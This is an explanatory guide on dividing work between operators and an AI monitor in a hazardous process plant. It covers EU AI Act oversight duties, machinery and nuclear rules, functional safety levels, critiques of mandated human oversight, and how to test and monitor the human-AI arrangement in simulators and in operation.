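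AI that monitors workers can count as high-risk under the list's employment category. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this category covers significant decisions, such as promotions or allocating shifts by past performance, but not assigning lunch hours. Detecting fatigue doesn't count as high-risk biometrics, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. A fatigue-detection camera that only sounds a buzzer in a mine truck is therefore probably not high-risk, but it may become so if the mine uses its records to decide who gets night shifts.

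### What the supplier and the user must do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The table applies the article's list of overseers' abilities to the reactor's AI monitor, as if the monitor were high-risk.

| What the overseer must be able to do | In the reactor |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and spot anomalies | The screen shows which sensors are missing |
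| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Training includes wrong advice |
| Interpret its output correctly | She can see the readings behind a diagnosis |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Her override holds until she releases it |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | "AI off" doesn't put the feed back up in a hot reactor |

The supplier can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the customer to carry out. If the manual requires two operators on shift, the customer has to provide them, because the European Commission's *Article 26* obliges customers to use the system according to its instructions. The reactor team should read the manual before the company approves the staffing plan.

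Article 26 also requires the organisation to:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative
- monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it may present a risk
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

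The duty to suspend use means a plant needs a tested way to run without the AI. Six months of logs may also not be enough, because if cooling fails once a year, they will often contain no failure. The engineer who checks the monitor should therefore keep logs longer where data protection law allows.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives workers a right to information but no say in the design. The Act also allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers, in a clause reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

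A plant owner that turns a general-purpose language model into a safety component legally becomes the supplier and takes on the design duties. The July amendments require the original supplier to provide documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A buyer should check the contract for that exclusion.

### The amended dates

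The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, with a year longer for regulated products. The technical standards weren't ready, and the EU postponed both dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the new timetable. These are the dates that matter most here:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Banned practices, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
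| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for listed uses, including infrastructure and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products; AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Older systems can remain exempt for much longer. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, and one lawful sale before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A monitor for power stations first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2031 without meeting Article 14. Whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change could matter a great deal to a supplier. A plant that wants Article 14's protections sooner can write them into the contract.

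### Machinery follows its own route

The Machinery Regulation covers products such as robots, mobile machines and their safety components, and replaces a directive from 2006. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of AI that affects a machine's safety. Until July 2026, such AI would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

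The July amendments moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent technical requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The Commission has to carry Article 14 of the AI Act over into machinery law, but it doesn't have to carry over Article 26. The manufacturer of a driverless mine truck will therefore have to design it for human oversight, but machinery law won't require the mine operator to appoint competent overseers. That duty will have to come from general workplace safety law.

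The Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It also requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that informs a remote supervisor and alerts that person to danger. Through this function, the supervisor may only start or stop the machine or bring it to a safe position and state. These narrow powers seem sensible for someone who may be watching several trucks through cameras.

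### US nuclear power

The NRC's reviewers use NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, to judge whether an applicant has designed a plant around what people can do. In this guidance, function analysis and allocation is a separate step that comes before task analysis, staffing and display design. The applicant first identifies the functions that keep the plant safe, such as removing heat from the core, and then states which conditions require each function, which readings show that it is working, and when it can stop.

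The applicant then allocates each function to people, to automation, to passive features such as gravity, or to a combination, and gives the technical basis. It must account for the work that automation leaves for people, including monitoring it, noticing when it degrades and taking over by hand. It must also describe the operators' overall role across all the functions. NUREG-0711 is guidance, so an applicant may propose another method but must persuade the reviewers that it works as well.

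By law, a conventional nuclear plant with one reactor operating must have at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift, all licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A senior operator must be in the control room, and a licensed person must be at the controls at all times. Only licensed people may manipulate controls that directly affect the reactor's power. A plant that installs an AI assistant, however good, still needs four licensed operators on each shift unless the NRC grants an exemption.

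The NRC accepts smaller crews when an applicant provides evidence. In 2021 it approved a plan by NuScale, a developer of small reactors, to run up to twelve reactors from one control room with three licensed operators, after NuScale had tested crews in a simulator. Because NuScale's design relies on conventional automation and passive cooling, the approval is a precedent for using simulator tests to justify a smaller crew, but not for relying on AI.

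The NRC's position on AI is still developing. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports on a workshop in September 2026, where officials said a revised strategy would follow within months. Much of it concerns the agency's own use of AI to reduce administrative work. Chief AI officer Caroline Carusone said that for AI in plants, the NRC needs to understand what a system does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. The agency is also evaluating where its regulatory approaches may have to change. For now, a plant owner has to fit AI into rules written for conventional equipment.

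In September 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to start from established safety and security engineering, plan for human and organisational factors, and manage an AI system throughout its life. How much scrutiny a system needs depends on the consequences if it fails and on how much autonomy it has. A document assistant that gives an operator an outdated flow limit for a pump has almost no autonomy, but its mistake could still damage the pump.

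### What functional safety standards demand

A trip is only useful if it works on the day it is needed. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and programmable protection, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. They begin with the hazard and work out how reliable the protection has to be:

allowed probability of failure = tolerable accident frequency ÷ frequency of demands

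Suppose that once every ten years the reactor's cooling fails badly enough to need the trip, and that the company will tolerate at most one runaway in 5,000 years. The trip must then fail on no more than 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002 of demands, or 1 in 500. The standards sort such targets into safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Allowed failures when called on |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
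| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

The reactor needs SIL 2. For hardware that wears out, engineers can estimate whether a design reaches the target. In a simple single-channel trip, the average probability of failure is roughly the rate of hidden dangerous faults multiplied by half the time between tests. With 0.004 such faults a year and a test every year, the probability is 0.002, which just meets the target. Testing every two years would double the probability to 0.004.

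Software fails because someone specified or wrote it wrongly, not because it wears out, so the standards control how people develop it. Engineers write down what the function must do, trace each requirement through the design to a test, and assess every later change. IEC 61511 also calls for keeping protection separate from ordinary control. A plant may count on its ordinary control system for no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, and this limit also applies to an AI monitor running on that system.

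Learned models fit this scheme poorly. Nobody can trace a requirement to the part of a neural network that recognises a failing pump, and every retraining counts as a change that needs assessing. The formula for worn hardware doesn't help either, because a model's mistakes depend on the situation rather than on wear. Repeating last year's test will give the same result and won't show how the model handles an unfamiliar fault.

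IEC 61508 lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. That entry dates from 2010, before today's models, and covers only one use of AI, so it is a weak basis for a general ban. The stronger objection to using AI is that there is no accepted way to show that a learned model meets the reactor's figure of 1 in 500 across all the faults it might face.

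The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are adequate for the first, the second needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for the third. The report also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that only helps engineers develop a system. It contains no requirements, but a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them, along with guidance and examples. The successor was still in draft in 2025, so a buyer should check its status before citing it in a tender.

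The reactor team avoids the problem because its trip uses fixed logic. The safety calculation assumes no benefit from the AI, but the plant still gets whatever early warning the AI provides.

### Britain's existing duties

Britain has no counterpart to Article 14 for workplaces. HSE says existing health and safety law covers AI. HSE expects a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety, with controls that reduce the risks, including those from cyber attacks, "so far as is reasonably practicable".

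Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer must take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, and in a prosecution the employer must prove that it could reasonably have done no more. Suppliers of equipment for use at work must test it and give customers safety information. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses the functional safety standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 as benchmarks, so an operator that departs from them needs to show that its approach is at least as safe.

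This approach has no start date to postpone and applies whether or not an AI system is "high-risk". But it gives employers less detail about what good oversight looks like, and they may learn only after an accident that an inspector expected more.

### Whether a duty to oversee can do harm

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that laws like Article 14 can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on algorithms that help governments make decisions. Some banned fully automated decisions, and others required human discretion or "meaningful" human involvement. All were based on the assumption that people could catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green found that the research mostly contradicts this. People accept bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

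He argues that once a law treats human oversight as a safeguard, an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. The public gets a false sense of security, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. Without the oversight rule, the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or do without it.

Chiodo and colleagues also argue that Article 14 takes too simple a view of the ways a person can be involved. The text seems open to this criticism, because a supplier could offer an accept button, a stop button and a paragraph about over-reliance, and claim to have covered the whole list. An earlier paper, *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), criticised the draft law for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring overseers to have competence, authority and support, but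 it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

A better rule would make the duty depend on proof that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding standards: the person can take over when the AI fails, can detect its errors, or can work with it so well that the pair does better than either alone. In the reactor team's invented test, the operator and the monitor together could meet the most demanding standard, since they got 93 diagnoses right and the monitor alone got 89. If the operator accepted all of the monitor's answers, the company couldn't claim her approval as a safeguard.

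Green proposes a similar remedy. He wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. He therefore objects to oversight that a law merely assumes is effective, but would allow oversight that has been tested.

It is harder to prove that oversight works in a plant than in an office. Nobody can wait 5,000 years to see whether it prevents runaways, so a regulator would have to accept substitutes, such as the share of planted errors that crews catch in a simulator. Companies might then train for the test. Even so, hazardous industries already limit how much reliability they claim for people. HSE's typical figure of one operator failure in ten demands restricts how much a safety calculation can rely on the operator, and NuScale had to test its crews before it could reduce their size.

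The AI Act allows the same approach, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". Future standards could require suppliers to measure how effective this oversight is, and to report how many of the system's errors trained operators caught and how long they took.

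## Testing the division of work before and during use

A company that counts an operator's oversight as a safeguard should be able to show that the oversight works, even if no regulator asks. For the reactor, the team has to test the alarm, fixed logic, AI monitor, operator and trip together, because each could pass its own test and the combination could still fail. The tests can run in five stages, from a tabletop discussion to use on the live process.

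| Stage | What happens | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | People act out each row of the function table | How they behave under pressure |
| Part-task trial | Operators practise one function, such as diagnosis, on recorded or simulated faults | Whether they can do it with everything else going on |
| Full simulator run | A whole crew handles a complete event | The effect of months of use |
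| Silent recording | The AI runs on live data, but nobody on shift sees its output | How the crew would respond to it |
| Limited use | The AI advises the crew on one reactor, under agreed conditions | How they would handle a very rare fault |

The nuclear industry also tests new control rooms in steps. A bibliography from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) includes work on moving from these checks to a final test of the whole system.

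### Walk-throughs and part-task trials

In a walk-through, someone reads out an event, such as a cooling failure on a night shift when the standby pump doesn't start. Each person then shows what they would look at, touch and say, while an observer notes the time. The team might discover that the window showing the monitor's diagnosis covers the coil pressure reading, which the operator needs to check the diagnosis. Moving a window is easy at this stage. The team should repeat the exercise for start-up, maintenance and the other conditions in its table.

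A part-task trial is a quick way to compare displays, because an operator can diagnose dozens of recorded faults in a day. The faults should be neither too easy nor too hard. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 101 psychology students ran a simulated chemical process with conventional automation. The process needed constant adjustment, which may have overwhelmed the students and hidden any effect of automation on their situation awareness. If every operator in the reactor trial diagnoses 38 of 40 faults correctly, or only 10, the team will learn little about which display is better.

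### Who should take part

Licensed operators are scarce and expensive, so the NRC has studied whether students can stand in for them. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared workload in three studies of simulated nuclear control rooms. The studies tested 71 students on a simplified touchscreen simulator, 18 expert operators on the same simulator, and 30 experts at conventional panels. The NRC says it recruited formerly licensed operators for its full-scale simulator to check the findings from novices.

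| Group | Share reporting high overall workload |
|---|---|
| Students, touchscreen | About 8% |
| Experts, touchscreen | 6% (1 of 18) |
| Experts, conventional panels | 40% (12 of 30) |

The students' ratings were distributed much like those of the experts on the same simulator, and the physiological measures did not differ significantly between the groups. Lin and colleagues conclude that trained novices can serve as models of experts. This goes further than the evidence, because failing to find a difference in a study with 18 experts doesn't prove there is none. The experts also reported significantly less demand on some kinds of spatial and visual attention.

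The experts on the touchscreen differed more from the experts at the conventional panels than from the students. The simulator may not be the only reason, because the experts at the conventional panels followed a realistic emergency procedure with 69 steps, while the touchscreen groups' procedure had 12. Even so, a team that tests on a simplified simulator could badly underestimate the workload in its own control room. A separate NRC comparison found that a touchscreen copy of a control panel reproduced the original's usability problems and made them worse.

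All three studies used simple tasks: checking a reading, watching for a change and operating a control. Students could therefore help the reactor team find a confusing button, but testing students wouldn't show whether an experienced operator would recognise a leaking coil. The full simulator runs need crews from several shifts, including recent recruits and people who didn't volunteer.

### Failures that don't announce themselves

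The easiest failure to simulate is a sudden, obvious shutdown of the AI, where the screen goes blank and the operator takes over. This tests whether she can run the process by herself, but she doesn't have to notice that anything is wrong or decide whether to rely on the software's output.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson sort the ways in which automation can cause trouble for people. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, presents the scheme, which draws on accidents with conventional automation. Its main groups are:

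- **Elementary failures.** The automation itself breaks down, for example because it loses power or contains a programming error.
- **Systemic failures.** The automation may work as designed, but a bad sensor misleads it, it operates outside the conditions it was designed for, it hides a broken component, or two automatic systems work against each other.
- **Breakdowns between people and automation.** The automation gives misleading support, enters a mode nobody expected or blocks an action the operator needs to take.

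A separate group covers human and organisational problems, such as poor training or a mistaken idea of how the automation works.

A sudden shutdown covers only part of the first group. The flight-control software in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents belongs in the second because it acted as designed on false data. Skraaning describes a nuclear scenario in which automation works toward its goals without detecting that parts of the process have failed, and hides those failures from the operator. His laboratory built a small simulator to study such cases with one operator at a time, but the 2024 presentation describes the plan and gives no results.

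The scheme doesn't show how often each failure happens, and researchers disagree about its limits. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, points to the limitations of the concept as the boundaries of the system expand. If a buyer changes the feedstock and the monitor then gives bad advice, for example, it isn't clear whether the automation has failed. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy*, propose a complementary classification. The reactor team doesn't need to settle this argument. It can use the categories as a checklist for writing scenarios such as these:

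| Case | What the trainer sets up | What a good crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong advice | The coil is leaking, but the monitor blames the pump motor | Notices the low coil pressure and doesn't start the standby pump by hand |
| One bad sensor | The flow meter sticks at a healthy value as the pump fails | Believes the rising temperature and looks for a cause |
| Gradual drift | The coil has been fouling for weeks, and the controller has opened the cooling valve further each day to compensate | Sees from the trend that the valve is almost fully open, and acts before it runs out of travel |
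| Two faults at once | The pump fails, and a faulty pressure sensor makes the fixed logic detect a leak, so it leaves the standby pump off | Proves that the coil is intact, or stops the reaction in time |
| A correct warning the crew distrusts | The monitor gives four false alerts, then a true one while the main display still looks normal | Checks an independent reading before dismissing the alert |

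The last case matters because people can become too sceptical as well as too trusting. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people rely on it too little afterwards.

As in training, most runs should contain correct advice or no fault, so that a crew can't pass by rejecting all the monitor's advice.

### What to measure

The simulator's log records exactly when each fault began, so timing should start then rather than at the first alarm. It should stop when the temperature is steady, because an operator who starts the pump at minute 5 may still have a hot reactor at minute 11.

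An average detection time can hide missed faults. Suppose eight crews detect a stuck flow meter in 3 minutes and two never detect it. Those two have no detection time, so a report that leaves them out would give an average of 3 minutes, even though 20% of the crews missed the fault.

| Measure | How to collect it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | From the start of the fault to the first sign that someone has noticed | Leaving out crews that never noticed |
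| Recovery time | From the start of the fault to a stable process | Stopping the clock at the first correct action |
| Missed interventions | Runs in which the crew should have acted and didn't, or acted too late | Counting a trip as a success for the crew |
| Unnecessary interventions | Runs in which the crew acted against a healthy process or correct advice | Testing only runs with faults |
| Workload | Ratings, physiological signals and performance on a second task | Relying on ratings alone |
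| Situation awareness | Pause the simulator, hide the screens and ask for current values, causes and likely changes | Asking only which readings matter |

In a second experiment, Le Blanc and colleagues measured how long the process stayed outside its limits, how many safety shutdowns occurred, and what participants knew when the simulation paused. They scored normal running and faults separately, which revealed a difference that a single score for the whole session would have obscured. When participants could choose which tasks to hand to the automation, the process ran better in normal conditions than under a fixed, intermediate level of automation, but participants handled faults no better.

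Workload is harder to assess. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a September 2025 report for the NRC by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes two simulator experiments in which people followed emergency procedures with help from conventional automation. In the second, 31 novices rated their workload at only about 17 out of 100. They seemed to have plenty of attention to spare, but they did poorly at a side task of watching a gauge.

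The physiological measures also conflicted. While participants watched for changes, oxygen levels in the brain suggested high demand, but heart rate and brain waves suggested low alertness. Watkins and colleagues attribute this to sustained watching, which usually takes effort and makes people less alert. A plant can't easily attach sensors to its operators, but it can easily add a second task in the simulator, such as answering routine calls, which may reveal problems that ratings miss.

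### The person, the AI and the two together

Accuracy figures for the AI alone can't settle whether the allocation works, because they leave out what the operator does with its answers. The reactor team expected 93 correct diagnoses out of 100 if she accepted the monitor's answers on familiar failures and relied on her own judgement for the rest. A simulator test might produce these invented results instead:

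| | Familiar failures right (of 90) | Unfamiliar failures right (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor alone | 86 | 3 | 89 |
| Operator alone | 77 | 7 | 84 |
| Operator with the monitor | 84 | 3 | 87 |

The monitor has made the operator better overall. But the pair does slightly worse than the monitor alone, and the operator has lost her advantage on unfamiliar failures, which was the main reason for giving her the diagnosis. If those failures are also the most dangerous, the plant may be less safe even though the total rose from 84 to 87. The team would have to change the display or the training and test again. Buying a monitor with a higher score wouldn't necessarily help.

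User satisfaction isn't enough to show that a division of work is sound. Operators may like a monitor because it saves them work, including checks they ought to make. People are also poor judges of their own effort. In an NRC reanalysis, both students and operators rated their workload lower than their physiological signals suggested. Watkins and colleagues found that participants' stated trust in the automation had little to do with how often they approved its recommendations. Satisfaction is still worth asking about, since people tend to find ways around a system they hate.

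### How many runs are enough

Suppose the crews complete 30 runs without missing a fault. If their true miss rate were 10%, they would still have about a 4% chance of such a clean record, since 0.9³⁰ is 0.042. At 95% confidence, the team can therefore say only that the miss rate is below about 10%. The general calculation for *n* clean runs is:

(1 − highest plausible miss rate)ⁿ = 0.05

If a crew catches the fault in all *n* test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. To show a miss rate below 1%, the team therefore needs about 300 runs without a miss. If the crew misses one fault, the total rises to about 475.

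These figures hold only if the runs are independent, but a crew that overlooks a stuck flow meter once is more likely to overlook it again. A rough correction is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of runs per crew and *r* is the similarity of results within a crew, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| 30 clean runs | Worth about | True miss rate could be as high as |
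|---|---|---|
| 30 crews, one run each | 30 independent runs | 10% |
| 6 crews, five runs each, *r* = 0.5 | 10 independent runs | 26% |
| 6 crews, five runs each, *r* = 1 | 6 independent runs | 39% |

Three hundred runs at four a day would occupy a simulator for 75 working days. With six crews, each would do 50 runs and would soon expect trouble every time, so the later runs would be poor evidence of how they perform on a quiet night shift. A plant probably can't prove a 1% miss rate this way. Thirty independent clean runs would roughly support HSE's typical figure of one operator failure in ten demands, and the trip has to provide the rest of the protection.

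Small samples also make it hard to compare two designs. With 31 people trying both versions of a task, Watkins and colleagues had about a 77% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, but only a 38% chance of detecting a medium-sized correlation, such as one between trust and performance. If a supplier tests eight operators and reports "no significant difference", that is very weak evidence that the two designs perform equally well.

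### Silent recording and limited use

Wang and Baiocchi use the term "silently deployed" for a system whose recommendations are recorded but not shown to the decision-maker. For the reactor, this stage would show how the monitor performs during filter cleaning and start-ups, and when data are missing. An engineer can compare each recommendation with what the operator did, and use the simulator to test those that differed from her actions. The supplier shouldn't update the software during the recording, or the results will be for an outdated version.

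Three months of recording can provide almost no information about rare faults. If cooling fails once a year on average, there is a 78% chance that it won't fail in those three months.

Limited use might begin with one reactor, on day shifts, during steady running, with the monitor only advising. The team should agree the conditions for withdrawal beforehand, because once people have invested in a system they can usually find a reason to excuse its latest mistake. Invented conditions for the reactor could include:

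- **Withdraw at once** if an operator follows advice that could have put water into the reactor, or if the monitor loses its data without showing it.
- **Withdraw until an engineer finds the cause** if the monitor detects fewer than 36 of the 40 recorded faults in the monthly replay.
- **Don't extend its use** if operators working without the monitor in the simulator take more than 5 minutes for a diagnosis that used to take 4.

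Any operator on shift can suspend the monitor, but only the process safety manager can bring it back. The crew should also practise working a shift without it, because until they have, they can't be sure that withdrawing it is safe.

### Why one early trial can mislead

With habituation, operators can become less careful or grow tired of false alerts, but experience can also teach them where the AI is reliable. The novices in the NRC experiment had only moderate trust in fairly reliable automation, and Watkins and colleagues warn that experience could raise both trust and complacency. A single session can't show how a crew will change with experience.

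Wang and Baiocchi show that displaying the AI's advice for a random half of the faults and hiding it for the others can give biased results, because an operator who has used the AI all month works differently without it than she did before she had it. They propose dividing people into groups that always have the AI, never have it, start using it at different times, or lose it at different times. Comparing these groups allows researchers to measure habituation and loss of skill separately.

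The design assumes an AI that doesn't change during the trial, and it needs more people than one reactor employs. A company with 12 similar control rooms could try it. A single plant could at least repeat the same kinds of simulator test after one, six and twelve months, with and without the monitor, using new faults each time.

### Warning signs in operation

Once the monitor is in regular use, the plant's own records can show that the division of work is changing.

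| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Operators accept almost all the AI's advice | They approve it without checking, or have no time to check | Compare acceptance with known accuracy, and test wrong advice in the simulator |
| Operators ignore alerts | Most alerts are false, come too late or go to someone who can't act | Review what happened after each ignored alert, then change the threshold or the recipient |
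| Unofficial workarounds appear | The design lacks something people need, or a required step takes too long | Ask operators to demonstrate the workaround without fear of punishment, then redesign the step or restore the missing check |
| Operators rarely take manual control | The automation is reliable and nobody has scheduled practice, or people fear blame for intervening | Schedule manual sessions, time a diagnosis without the AI and review how managers treat interventions |

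Comparing the number of diagnoses operators rejected with the number that were wrong can show whether a high acceptance rate is a problem. Suppose the monitor gives 1,000 diagnoses and later checks show that 50 were wrong. If operators rejected only 2, they must have accepted at least 48 wrong ones. The plant should make this comparison separately for each kind of task, because an overall rate could hide a serious problem with one kind. In the experiment by Watkins and colleagues, participants approved nearly all the recommendations on some tasks and far fewer on others.

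Ignored alerts also need a closer look before anyone blames the operators, because with rare faults most of the alerts may be false.

### Changes that reopen the allocation

Some changes can make old test results worthless without producing any warning signs. The team should list these changes in the plant's normal procedure for approving modifications, so that anyone proposing one has to consider how it affects the division of work between people and AI.

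| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version, retraining, a different set of sensors | Replay of recorded faults and silent recording; simulator runs if the advice or display changes |
| Authority | The monitor may now adjust the feed | All five stages |
| Staffing | No supervisor at night; one operator covers two reactors | Walk-through, then full simulator runs with the smaller crew |
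| Experience | Most operators have never worked without the monitor | Simulator runs without it |
| Process | A new feedstock, a larger batch, a different trip limit | The time budget first, then every test that relied on it |

A process change can make the division of work fail even if the software stays the same. Suppose a larger batch cuts the time before a runaway from 12 minutes to 10. When the standby pump fails, the operator still needs 7 minutes after the alarm at minute 2, so she finishes at minute 9. If the trip still acts about 1.5 minutes before the runaway, it will stop the reaction at about minute 8.5, and she will lose the batch every time even though she responded correctly.

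Small changes can add up too. Ten adjustments to alert thresholds may each look harmless but together double the number of alerts. The team should schedule a regular full review, perhaps once a year, and hold it even if no single change has been large enough to require one.
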